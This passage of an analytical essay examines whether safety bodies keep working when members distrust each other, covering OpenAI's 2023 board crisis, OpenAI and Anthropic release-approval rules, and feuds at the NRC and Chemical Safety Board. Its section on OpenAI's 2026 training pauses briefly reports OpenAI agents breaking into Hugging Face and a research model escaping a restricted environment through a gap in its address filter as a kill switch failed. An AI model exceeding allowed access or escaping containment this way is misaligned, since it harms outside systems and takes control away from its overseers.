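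The employees' letter shows how strong this pressure was, but it is weaker evidence of what they thought of Altman's honesty. An employee had good reason to sign whether or not she thought the board was right. Her signature was one of hundreds and would hardly affect the outcome. If she signed and the board held out, Microsoft had a job for her. If she refused and Altman returned, she might be one of about 25 people whose names were missing. If she owned shares, she had another reason to sign. The first hundred signatures are probably better evidence of opinion at OpenAI than the last hundred.

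The power view leaves out that the board needed the employees' trust and had done little to earn it. On Friday the board had, or thought it had, the chief technology officer and the chief scientist on its side, but on Monday both signed the letter. Both said they had been afraid for the company, and neither mentioned fearing for their shares. The directors also asked hundreds of people to believe a serious accusation without details. Most employees presumably knew Altman much better than they knew Toner, who, as Sutskever recalled, lived in Washington at least part of the time and did not attend every board meeting in person.

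### Could the directors have won?

Nobody can rerun that weekend, so any answer is conjecture.

The most obvious thing the board could have tried was explaining the dismissal more fully. Nadella and Murati both wanted this, and in their letter the employees objected to how the board had dismissed Altman. If the directors had published three or four documented incidents on Friday, and Murati had publicly confirmed the ones she witnessed, some employees would probably have hesitated to sign. But many of the known complaints were about poor communication and confused management, which may not have seemed worth losing a popular chief executive over. Murati heard the board's reasons in full and still wanted him back. An explanation without her support might have made things worse, since employees would have asked why the new chief executive wasn't defending it.

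Better legal advice beforehand might have helped more. The directors had some advice, since WilmerHale interviewed some of the old board's advisers, but OpenAI has not published what those advisers said or when. A good lawyer would presumably have confirmed that the board could dismiss Altman, though its legal authority was never the real problem. The lawyer could also have told the directors to interview the people Sutskever suggested in his memo, and perhaps to put Altman on leave during a short outside inquiry. The board would then have had firsthand evidence and Altman's answers before deciding. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters, and experienced advisers can partly make up for that.

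But a two-week inquiry would have given Altman two weeks to organize, and Sutskever feared Altman would use any warning to stop the discussions. That fear seems reasonable, given that Altman's supporters organized in four days.

A full board of nine could have changed the result in either direction. If Hoffman, Hurd and Zilis had stayed, the four directors who removed Altman would have needed a fifth vote. Zilis had raised concerns about Altman internally, so she might have supplied it, but the board might also have settled for a reprimand. If OpenAI had instead replaced the three with experienced outsiders, the new directors might have insisted on an inquiry first, and a dismissal backed by seven directors would have been harder to call a coup. But with a larger board, more people could have leaked the plan.

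Microsoft could still have hired everyone under any of these changes. The board could have called Nadella on Thursday, shown him its evidence and asked him to give the new chief executive a few weeks before making offers to the staff. He testified that a director should have contacted him first, so he might have listened, but he might also have phoned Altman.

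## Whether release approvals hold when people do not believe each other

Boards rarely dismiss a chief executive, but a large AI company approves new models several times a year, usually through a written procedure that people agreed on when they were not fighting. In principle, they could keep following it after they stop believing each other. A tester can write a report for a manager she dislikes, and he can read it carefully even if he has a low opinion of her.

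### Who writes, who reviews and who decides

OpenAI's staff first run automated tests of what a new model can do. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model's abilities count as High if they significantly increase a known kind of severe risk, and as Critical if they could create a new kind. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report. If the model has crossed either threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, and the risk that remains.

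Under OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, a Preparedness team was responsible for this testing. OpenAI later denied disbanding that team. Whoever does the testing now, the reports still go to the Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend a release or ask for more evidence or stronger safeguards. The group is supposed to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

OpenAI's advisory group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate decides, though a committee of the board can delay a release, according to OpenAI (2025). *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* reports that under the first framework, the chief executive also appointed the group's members for one-year terms. An adviser on those terms who kept recommending delays would have reason to wonder whether they would be reappointed.

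According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also records why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. This could help a divided group, because if one of those conditions later came true, a member could point that out without accusing anyone of lying.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer are still the signatories under the policy that took effect in July 2026. Before they decide, company experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust later receive the decision and those criticisms. The policy gives them no procedure for overturning the decision, although directors who disagreed strongly could presumably overrule the chief executive or replace him.

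The one exception is that the board and the trust must both approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other companies already create. But the report's writers have a lot of influence over how heavily the case seems to depend on that argument.

Two signatures give less protection when both signatories rely on the same information. Suppose each has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. If they investigate separately, they both miss it 9% of the time. But if both rely on a draft that leaves out a bad result, the second signature adds almost nothing. The signatories may also be used to taking each other's word. At Anthropic, they are the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer. In October 2024 the company gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, who had founded Anthropic with Amodei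 and others.

The best protection against an incomplete draft is probably having many other people read it. Anthropic has to share the full report with at least 200 employees, so a tester whose result was left out has a fair chance of noticing. She can then report the omission anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to someone else. At OpenAI, employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Omissions are harder to find in a summary, and an employee has to suspect something before she asks for one.

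### The exemption that Murati checked

Before OpenAI had a Preparedness Framework, it had a Deployment Safety Board that reviewed new models before release. One model nearly missed that review, according to sworn testimony from Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer at the time. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

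According to TokenFeed, Murati had contacted Jason Kwon, OpenAI's general counsel, and then made sure the model went through the board anyway. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that when Altman testified the following week, Musk's lawyers cited her testimony and that of other former colleagues to attack his credibility. Altman's general defense was that people had misunderstood each other, which could be true here. A lawyer might have said that an update probably didn't need a new review, and Altman might have heard a final ruling. Murati's remedy works either way, because she only had to ask the person who had supposedly made the decision.

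This sign-off held partly because trust had already broken down. A chief technology officer who trusted Altman completely would have had little reason to write to the general counsel. She would have accepted the exemption, and the Deployment Safety Board would not have reviewed the model. Distrust therefore does not always disable safety bodies, since here it prompted a useful check.

Her position also helped, because she could easily reach the general counsel and was senior enough to send the model for review after the chief executive had told her it was unnecessary. A junior engineer with the same suspicion might not have dared to do either.

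If nobody had checked, the Deployment Safety Board could not have objected, because it can't review a model that nobody sends it. Its records would have looked normal, since the model would not have appeared in them, so it is hard to say how common such cases are. Outsiders know about this one because Murati caught it and a lawyer later asked her about it in a lawsuit.

When several senior people could check a claim, each may leave it to the others. Suppose three executives hear that the lawyers have exempted a model, and each independently has a 30% chance of asking the lawyers about it. The chance that at least one asks is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If each assumes that another has probably asked, and the individual chance falls to 10%, the chance that anyone asks is only about 27%. These numbers are invented, but giving one person the job of asking every time would help much more than adding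 a fourth executive. It would also be less insulting, because a routine question doesn't single anyone out.

### GPT-4 in India

According to NeuronFeed, former OpenAI safety researcher Rosie Campbell testified at the trial that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it.

TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. It also reports that the deployment in India was one of the warning signs that led the old board to dismiss Altman. The comparison with xAI was reasonable to raise against Musk, but it does not explain why the review came too late.

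In Campbell's account, nobody made a false claim that a colleague could have checked. Microsoft already had the model, and its engineers could put it into Bing whether or not OpenAI's board had finished. A requirement for approval only stops people who cannot go ahead without it. If the model had needed a password that the Deployment Safety Board released after its review, it would not have mattered whether anyone at Microsoft remembered or respected the board.

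The case also involved two companies, which makes it easier for everyone to assume someone else has handled the review. An OpenAI employee who heard about the test might reasonably have thought Microsoft had permission, and a Microsoft engineer might have thought OpenAI's internal procedures were OpenAI's business. Even if both were honest and trusted each other, the model would still have reached the public without a review.

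Timing also matters. Murati asked her question before the release, when the answer could still affect it. Someone who discovered the test in India after it began could stop it, but could not undo whatever the model had already told people.

### When OpenAI stopped its own training

OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 are the best recent evidence that a safety rule can hold when it is expensive to follow. The order of events in OpenAI's own documents is more complicated than the common account, in which the company rated its model Astra as Critical and therefore paused a large training run.

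OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) cover the main dates. The last row of the table comes from TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| After its agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI paused some training of its newest models for two weeks |
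| August 7 | It announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | It disclosed the two-week pause and said its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| August 28 | It restarted the large run |
| September 1 | It formally rated Astra as Critical and judged the safeguards good enough for release |
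| Late September | It paused training again, after another model escaped a restricted environment on September 20 |

The formal rating came four days after the large run restarted. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) also reported the pause and linked it to the cyberattack in its headline.

The two-week pause is fairly weak evidence for the power of a written rule, because OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company's systems and most companies would stop to fix that with or without a rule. The restrictions on Astra are better evidence, because Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident and outsiders had not seen its test results. OpenAI reached its conclusion on the evening of August 6 and announced it the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the model's development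 because the Preparedness Framework required it to. For a Critical model, safeguards have to be in place during development as well as at release. The earlier break-in had probably made everyone more cautious, though, so it is hard to know whether the rule would have been enough on its own.

Following the rule took time and resources. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored.

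The rule's most promising feature is that people only had to agree that nobody had shown Astra was below the Critical threshold, not that it was dangerous. Suppose Ruth thinks a model is safe, Daniel thinks it isn't, and neither believes the other's reading of the tests. If their company stops only when the group agrees there is a danger, the model goes ahead because they can't settle the argument. Their disagreement becomes a reason to stop if the company must instead wait until the group can rule out the danger.

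OpenAI's monitoring works similarly. When the system sends a highest-priority alarm, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, so nobody has to persuade the others to pause it.

Under this kind of rule, a stubborn or spiteful member can delay a safe model by refusing to be convinced. The rule also still requires trust, because somebody has to decide when the evidence is good enough to rule the danger out. At OpenAI, that decision ultimately belongs to the company's leaders. OpenAI does not say in its posts who argued for the pauses or whether anyone argued against them. The posts show that the company can follow its own rule even when this is to its disadvantage, but the people involved may have trusted each other.

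The framework was also slightly out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was still planning the rewrite on August 18, 2026, eleven days after the warning about Astra.

People can also follow a procedure properly and reach the wrong answer. OpenAI restarted the large run after tightening security in its training environments. Less than a month later, a research model found a gap in the system that filters which internet addresses it can reach, and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot. The company had also judged Astra's safeguards sufficient on September 1, but later shelved the launch because of failed safety tests. That reversal is mildly reassuring, because the company let new evidence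 overturn its approval rather than defending it because people had already signed it.

### Anthropic rewrites its promise

OpenAI followed a rule that it could have changed. Anthropic announced a change to one of its own rules on February 24, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Its earlier policy had committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the stricter industry-wide recommendations if others do not.

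Anthropic's reason is that the overall danger depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

A pause by one company may achieve little if three others release similar models the next month, and a company that expects to break a promise should probably withdraw it openly first. But a promise is most valuable when keeping it is inconvenient. Some critics say Anthropic employees had described the company's old policy to them as a firm commitment, and those critics now have less reason to rely on its next commitment.

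The two people who sign Anthropic's risk assessments, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, also propose changes to the policy that governs those assessments. The board approves the changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can advise against a change but cannot veto it, although it could later replace the directors who voted for it. In April, two months after rewriting the policy, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, according to the company's update log (Anthropic, 2026).

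Some commitments to delay remain, but they apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or would dramatically speed up AI progress. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI, calls this a very high bar.

Even then, one of two conditions must hold. The first is that Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In that case it will delay until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is that Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. It would then have to match them before going ahead.

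The second condition is hard to meet. Suppose Anthropic has four competitors and a 70% chance of getting strong evidence of good safety measures for each. If the chances are independent, it gets that evidence for all four only about 24% of the time, and one careless or secretive company is enough to cancel the commitment. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies, and says it will use its best judgment, so outsiders still have to trust the people who make that judgment. Anthropic also remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, as any AI company is without such a commitment.

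An earlier and much smaller episode shows how a group can take its own rules seriously and still loosen them. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days later than its policy allowed. Disclosing such a short delay suggests that the company cared about the rule. But its revised policy then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic said this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests, which is plausible, and people do learn that some of their rules were badly designed. However, a group under pressure can give the same explanation, and may sincerely believe it.

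A written rule is still harder to abandon quietly. Anthropic had to publish the new policy and log the changes, so anyone could compare it with the old one. An informal understanding among executives could have faded without anyone outside noticing.

But publicity only makes the rule more expensive to change. Suppose weakening a public promise costs a company $100 million in lost goodwill and departing staff, and each week of delay costs it $50 million. The company will keep its promise if that means waiting a week. If it means waiting 13 weeks, the delay costs $650 million, and the company can save $550 million by weakening the promise. On these invented numbers, the rule would fail for the long pauses that a really dangerous model might need.

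The two companies fit this pattern, since OpenAI's delays in August lasted weeks and Anthropic's old promise had no time limit. But two cases can't establish the pattern, and Anthropic gave a reason that had nothing to do with saving money. Anthropic also changed its promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind, so nobody knows which its leaders would have chosen.

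## Whether legal authority protects a divided regulator

AI companies write their own safety rules and can change them. A safety body created by Congress is in a stronger position because no chief executive can take away its members' legal powers. If legal power protects a body whose members have stopped trusting each other, government agencies should keep working fairly well when their members quarrel.

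Two American agencies make a good test of whether legal authority protects a divided regulator. Each has five seats, which the president fills with the Senate's consent, and each has had a chair whom colleagues came to distrust. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, kept making major decisions throughout its feud. The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, fell years behind in its work. The comparison is imperfect because the Chemical Safety Board isn't really a regulator. It can recommend changes after an accident, but it can't fine a company or shut a plant.

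### A chair who runs the staff

Under a 1974 law, the NRC's five commissioners have one vote each, equal responsibility, and a right to all the information they need for their work. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, reviewers complained that nobody was accountable for running the agency, and some wanted to replace the commission with a single administrator. President Carter and Congress kept the commission, but in 1980 they gave the chair much more power. This history comes from *A Crisis of Leadership* (2011), a report by the Republican staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. They wrote it to criticize the NRC's Democratic chair, Gregory Jaczko, though they quote the laws and the old hearings at length.

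The chair supervises the staff through the agency's top career official, the executive director for operations. The chair also prepares the budget, develops policy proposals and leads the response to an emergency. The other commissioners keep the final say on policy. When it is unclear whether a matter counts as policy, they can decide by majority vote, as one of them explained to Congress (Apostolakis (2011), in *Testimony of Commissioner George Apostolakis*). So the chair can't legally settle a dispute just by calling the decision administrative.

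The commissioners can claim a decision only if they know about it, and they learn most of what they know from papers by staff who work for the chair. In 1980, one commissioner warned that the new arrangement would cause "friction and distrust within the Commission" and distract it from safety. This happened under at least two chairs. In the late 1990s, Shirley Jackson also took a strict view of the chair's powers, and her former chief of staff told the House committee that it caused friction with her colleagues. Two chairs had similar fights over the same law, so the law probably caused some of the distrust. It can't be the whole explanation, because most chairs worked under it without much trouble.

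### The Yucca Mountain review

In September 2008 the NRC agreed to review the Department of Energy's application to store highly radioactive waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The law gave the commission three years to decide. By 2010 the Obama administration wanted to drop the project. Obama had made Jaczko chair in 2009. Jaczko used to work for Harry Reid, a Nevada senator who had long opposed the project.

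On October 4, 2010, senior NRC officials told staff in a memo to follow the next year's proposed budget for the Yucca project, although Congress had not passed it. That budget included money for an "orderly closure" of the work. Jaczko's office had supplied the instruction, and he soon used it to stop the staff from finishing their safety evaluation.

Hubert Bell, the NRC's inspector general, whose office is part of the agency but investigates it independently, spent seven months on the case. He reported in June 2011 and then testified at a hearing, published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The NRC Inspector General Report on the NRC Chairman's Unilateral Decision* (2012). Bell found that Jaczko had acted within his budget powers, as the NRC's general counsel had advised. But he also found that Jaczko had given three of the other four commissioners varying amounts of information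 about his plan and had not spoken to the fourth before the memo went out. Jaczko nevertheless told the executive director that all four had been informed and supported it. Commissioner William Magwood later complained that Jaczko had never told him the plan was to shut the program down, and said Jaczko replied that he should have asked.

Jaczko said the findings confirmed that his actions were consistent with the law (Jaczko, in *Statement of NRC Chairman Gregory B. Jaczko*). Bell found nothing illegal, although one of his deputies accepted that someone could see the withholding as contrary to the intent of the 1980 law. Jaczko kept within his powers as chair but was not candid.

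Bell's office pointed out that any commissioner could have proposed a vote to take the decision away from Jaczko. Representative Joe Barton asked how a commissioner could do that without knowing what was going on. That is a good objection to relying on legal powers alone, but it doesn't explain why a later proposal failed. On October 6, two days after the memo, Commissioner William Ostendorff proposed that the staff keep working on the evaluation. He knew enough by then to object, and he had the legal right to a vote, but his proposal failed for lack of a majority because two commissioners chose not to take part.

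Their reasons are less certain. Ostendorff's chief of staff told the House committee that Magwood had felt too much political pressure from Jaczko, but this was secondhand. Magwood himself recalled in writing that Jaczko was agitated and threatened to call the White House or members of Congress, a threat Magwood did not take seriously.

The commissioners also had to rule on whether the Department of Energy could withdraw its application. A panel of NRC judges had ruled that it could not. Apostolakis abstained, and the other four had voted by October 29, 2010, but the commission still had not ruled by the following June. Jaczko told Ostendorff he was worried that a 2–2 tie would leave the judges' decision unresolved, although a tie normally lets such a decision stand. The commission's procedures gave members ten business days to vote, but nobody enforced the deadline, and by custom the commission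 did not issue a ruling until every member had agreed to the final order. One reluctant member could therefore hold up a decision for months. The commission finally announced in September 2011 that it was evenly divided.

Jaczko does not deserve all the blame, because the review did not restart when he left in 2012. In August 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the NRC to resume it, and wrote that the commission was "simply flouting the law" (World Nuclear News' *US court rules on Yucca Mountain*). The review probably stayed stopped because the White House still opposed the project and Congress had stopped providing new money for it. Jaczko's secrecy better explains why his colleagues were so angry about how he stopped the review.

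### Four commissioners against one

On October 13, 2011, the other four commissioners, two Democrats and two Republicans, complained about Jaczko to the White House chief of staff, William Daley. Their letter, which they did not intend for the public (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2011), accused him of bullying senior staff, ordering them to withhold or change information meant for the commission, and ignoring the majority's will. They also wrote to Jaczko, listing incidents such as his storming out of a meeting while a colleague was speaking. They told Daley that the commission no longer worked as well as it should, but that they had kept doing its work and would continue to.

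Daley urged all five commissioners to find a third party they trusted to help settle their differences, according to Beyond Nuclear's *White House urges NRC Commissioners to resolve differences* (2011), an antinuclear group's summary of a Politico report. The advice was mild, given that four of them had just told him the fifth was damaging the agency.

Bell finished another investigation in June 2012. His findings, which he summarized in the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2012), support parts of both sides' accounts.

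One accusation was that Jaczko had wrongly taken emergency powers after the March 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, which the NRC does not regulate. Bell found that he had not exceeded his authority. His ordinary powers covered what he did, he made no policy for American reactors on his own, and he made reasonable efforts to keep the other commissioners informed. But Jaczko would not say clearly whether he was using emergency powers, which made it harder for the others to hold him to the reporting duties that come with them.

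Bell was more critical of how Jaczko handled information. Jaczko had told a senior official to change the staff's recommendation in one paper, and had the views of the two top career officials removed from another, on the safety lessons of Fukushima. The commissioners eventually saw what had been removed, partly because they talked to senior managers themselves, so the general counsel thought Jaczko had met the legal requirement. The law was unclear about how much a chair could shape the staff's proposals. In 1980 a Senate committee had described the chair as someone who simply passes them along, while a House committee had expected the chair to guide and develop them. Two earlier chairs told Bell they had passed on the staff's views unchanged and argued against them, if necessary, when they voted.

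Bell also identified more than 15 incidents in which Jaczko's behavior had not supported open, collaborative work. Senior officials and commissioners described some of these as attempts to bully them into taking his side. None of the people Bell interviewed would have hesitated to bring Jaczko a safety problem, but some avoided him and might limit what they told him. An official may immediately report a cracked pipe to a frightening boss but keep quiet about a half-formed doubt, and a commission that sets policy needs to hear about doubts too. Bell found that Jaczko's testimony to Congress conflicted in five areas with what senior officials had told investigators.

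### Jaczko's defense and Markey's rival account

Jaczko had denied most of these accusations at a House hearing in December 2011. According to the American Geosciences Institute, he admitted only that he had once temporarily withheld some information, and said he was "just very passionate about safety". CBS News reported that he also refused to resign and told the committee that the agency had performed very well under him. The NRC had recently ranked as the best place to work in the federal government, which gave his claim some support, although most of its employees presumably never went to a meeting with him. When Bell's second report came out, Jaczko said it showed "no wrongdoing" (Dalton (2012), in *Jaczko Did Not Exceed Authority On Fukushima Accident, Report Concludes*).

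Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman, gave a different explanation. His staff had obtained thousands of pages of the commissioners' emails and other documents, and concluded that the real dispute was over safety. According to his office, Jaczko wanted to act quickly on the lessons of Fukushima and the other four commissioners kept trying to slow him down.

Jaczko had proposed a task force of senior staff within a week of the accident. In July 2011 the task force made 12 recommendations. He wanted the commission to vote on each within 90 days and finish the work within five years. Magwood and Commissioner Kristine Svinicki wanted a new group of staff to first plan how to evaluate the recommendations, and the commission to then vote on those plans. In October the majority also chose a slower procedure for a rule on how reactors should cope with a long power failure. Markey's staff thought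 this could delay the rule by up to two years.

After Jaczko explained one of his votes, Magwood emailed Svinicki to ask what color the sky was on Jaczko's planet. In July, aides to several commissioners discussed by email how their bosses could vote together to "regain control" of the task force's report. The other four commissioners had become a faction, while Jaczko was withholding information from them.

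Markey was not neutral, since Jaczko had once worked in his office. Markey's staff also chose which emails to quote. They treated a wish to consult outsiders before ordering expensive changes as obstruction, when it can be ordinary caution. Fukushima can't have started the quarrel, because Jaczko had withheld information about Yucca Mountain from his colleagues five months before the accident. Two of Jaczko's four critics were Democrats whom Obama had appointed.

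Still, Markey was right that they disagreed about substance. Jaczko told the House committee that his views differed from his colleagues' and that their votes made this clear. It seems most likely that the commission had a real policy dispute and a chair who handled it badly. Each problem made the other worse, because a commissioner who thought Jaczko was hiding things had a reason to slow down anything he proposed, and Jaczko, seeing this, had a reason to tell them less.

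### What the nuclear commission still decided

The commission kept making decisions despite the feud. The table lists its main decisions on Fukushima and new reactors from the accident to the spring of 2012.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| March 23, 2011 | Set up the Fukushima task force |
| July 12, 2011 | Approved the release of its report |
| August 19, 2011 | Gave staff 21 days to say which recommendations could start without delay |
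| October 18, 2011 | Agreed how to proceed with the first of them |
| February 9, 2012 | Cleared two new reactors at Vogtle, Georgia |
| March 12, 2012 | Ordered safety upgrades at existing reactors |
| March 30, 2012 | Cleared two new reactors at Summer, South Carolina |

The October vote came five days after the four commissioners wrote to the White House. The licenses for Vogtle were the first for new American reactors in more than 30 years. The commission approved them 4–1, on condition that the company inspect and test important valves in the cooling system (Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Concludes Hearing on Vogtle New Reactors*). Jaczko voted no because the company had not made a binding promise to adopt the changes prompted by Fukushima. He said he could not support the licenses "as if Fukushima never happened" (Swartz, 2012). The Summer vote was also 4–1, and this time one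 condition dealt with extreme natural events (Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Concludes Hearing on Summer New Reactors, Combined Licenses to Be Issued*).

Jaczko thought these were bad decisions, and others may agree. But he made his case and lost, and the staff issued the licenses. Equal votes on a commission are supposed to prevent the chair from overruling the majority, and they did so here, even though Jaczko had a large role in running the agency and considered the outcome unsafe.

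How the members divided mattered more than how much they disliked each other. The four commissioners opposing Jaczko could always outvote him, however bad relations became. On the Yucca appeal, one member abstained and the others split evenly, so the commission deadlocked, even though relations were probably better then than by the time of the Vogtle vote.

The feud slowed the commission down. The House committee's Republican staff found that members had started insisting on formal votes for matters they used to settle informally, because they no longer trusted Jaczko to carry out an unwritten agreement. Career staff had to choose between a majority that set policy and a chair who supervised them. Even these investigators, who had reason to make the situation sound alarming, wrote that the career staff's commitment had so far kept the feud from compromising safety, though they also thought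 the situation could not go on.

It ended in May 2012, when Jaczko announced that he would resign once the Senate confirmed a successor. Bell had not yet published his second report.

### The Chemical Safety Board under Moure-Eraso

The Chemical Safety Board started work in 1998, and in the early 2010s it had about 40 employees and a budget of about $11 million a year. The NRC asked for about $1.04 billion and 3,981 full-time positions for 2012. Bell's office, the part of the NRC that investigated Jaczko, had 58 employees and $10.86 million, roughly the same resources as the whole Chemical Safety Board.

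The board's chair also runs its staff, and combining the two roles has caused trouble since the beginning. In 2000 the Justice Department had to issue a legal opinion on which powers belonged to the chair and which to the whole board.

Rafael Moure-Eraso, a professor of occupational health, became the board's chair in June 2010. Two months earlier, an explosion and fire at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, had killed seven workers. The board approved its final report in May 2014, more than four years after the accident. Washington State's workplace safety agency, which by law had six months to issue citations, had proposed a fine of more than $2 million by October 2010. Tesoro then contested the fine for years, so a deadline doesn't guarantee a quick end to a case, but it does force an agency to reach a first conclusion.

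The board's other well-known case from this time stalled because the board could only make recommendations, and it would have stalled even if its members had got along. Three accidents at the Hoeganaes metal powder plant in Gallatin, Tennessee, killed five workers between January and May 2011. The board finished its report around the end of that year and repeated its earlier call for a national rule on combustible dust. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which would have had to write the rule, dropped it from its agenda in 2017.

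Moure-Eraso blamed the delays on a heavy workload and a small staff, and he had a point. Members of Congress had asked the board to investigate the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster, and the last volumes of its report did not come out until 2016. The board also had to investigate a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, and the 2013 fertilizer explosion that killed 15 people in West, Texas. With 40 people, it could not assign investigators to a new disaster without taking them off an old one.

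But Moure-Eraso's colleagues and employees also complained about how he ran the board. Beth Rosenberg resigned from it in 2014 after less than a year and a half. She told a House hearing that June that the board's leaders treated disagreement as disloyalty and that staff feared retaliation. In a report published the same day, Republican staff on the House oversight committee, which had also investigated Jaczko, blamed Moure-Eraso's management for slow investigations and the loss of experienced staff. The Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general, a nonpartisan official who also oversees the board, had reported in 2013 that the board needed to finish investigations sooner and that staff turnover was one cause of the delays.

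A quarrel at the top can do lasting damage to a small agency by driving staff away. If five of its 20 investigators leave because they can't stand the atmosphere, the agency loses a quarter of them, probably including the only people who know some of the open cases well. Five people leaving the NRC would be about one in 800 of its staff.

Vacancies made the quarrel worse. In January 2015 only three of the board's five seats were filled. At a public meeting in California, Moure-Eraso and a newly arrived member, Manuel Ehrlich, outvoted the third, Mark Griffon. They canceled internal orders that had let the members share control with the chair, and closed three old investigations. On a full board, two people could not have done this alone. The next board soon reversed the decision, but the vote shows that rules give a body little protection when a bare majority can cancel them.

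In March 2015 Republican and Democratic members of the House committee asked President Obama to remove Moure-Eraso. He resigned later that month, about three months before his term was due to end.

### One member, then three

The second crisis makes it easier to separate the effects of conflict from those of empty seats. Katherine Lemos became chair in April 2020. The only other member left within weeks, so she ran the board alone until Steve Owens and Sylvia Johnson joined in early 2022.

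The board completed one investigation in 2020 and three in 2021. Quarrels between members can't explain the low output, because the board had only one member for nearly all of that time. The pandemic made it harder to visit accident sites, and the board was short of investigators. The first Trump administration had also repeatedly proposed closing the board, which probably made hiring harder.

Afterwards, an advocacy group, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, criticized Lemos's spending, and she fell out with her new colleagues over how to run the agency. In June 2022 she announced that she would leave in July, with almost three years left in her term. She wrote that the board's recent priorities had eroded her confidence in its ability to focus on its mission.

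By September 2022, the board had completed three investigations that year, as many as in all of 2021, and at least 17 were still open. At its average pace since the start of 2020, it would have needed almost seven years to finish them, even if it had opened no new ones. But by the end of 2023, the board reported that it had cleared its backlog.

Several other things changed at about the time the fighting stopped, and they could also explain why the work sped up. A new member arrived in 2023, the board hired more investigators, and its leaders made old cases a priority. The slow years of 2020 and 2021 are better evidence, and they suggest that the board could fall badly behind without any feud. The Moure-Eraso years suggest that a feud could make things worse, mainly by driving out staff whom the board couldn't easily replace.

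### Why one body kept deciding

Both bodies had five seats on paper, so the number of seats cannot explain the difference. But all the NRC's seats were filled during the feud, so the four other members could form a majority without the hostile chair. On a board with only two or three members, the others may be too few to do that.

The NRC's permanent staff were probably even more important. Thousands of engineers and lawyers kept inspecting plants and reviewing applications whether or not the commissioners were speaking to each other. At Vogtle, the commissioners had to judge whether the staff's review was good enough, and the staff had finished most of the work before the vote. At the Chemical Safety Board, a few dozen people did all the work, and the chair could affect the daily lives of nearly all of them.

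The NRC also usually had someone waiting for its answer. A company that wants to build a reactor loses money every month the commission delays, and it will complain. Nobody has the same financial interest in a prompt accident report. The families of the workers killed in Anacortes wanted one but could do little to speed it up. Deadlines seem to work best when someone with money or a good lawyer wants the decision. A formal deadline alone puts less pressure on a regulator than it appears to, and the NRC missed its three-year limit on Yucca Mountain.

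Outside investigators helped in both cases, but slowly. Bell established facts that neither party's staff could have credibly established, since one side was trying to force Jaczko out and the other to defend him. But Bell couldn't order Jaczko to behave differently, and his second report came out only after Jaczko had decided to leave.

Neither chair's colleagues could remove him. The president can demote an NRC chair to ordinary commissioner at any time, so Obama could have demoted Jaczko the day the letter arrived. The Chemical Safety Board's chair has more protection, because the law allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In practice, both men stayed for months after their colleagues denounced them, and left when they had lost too much support in Washington.

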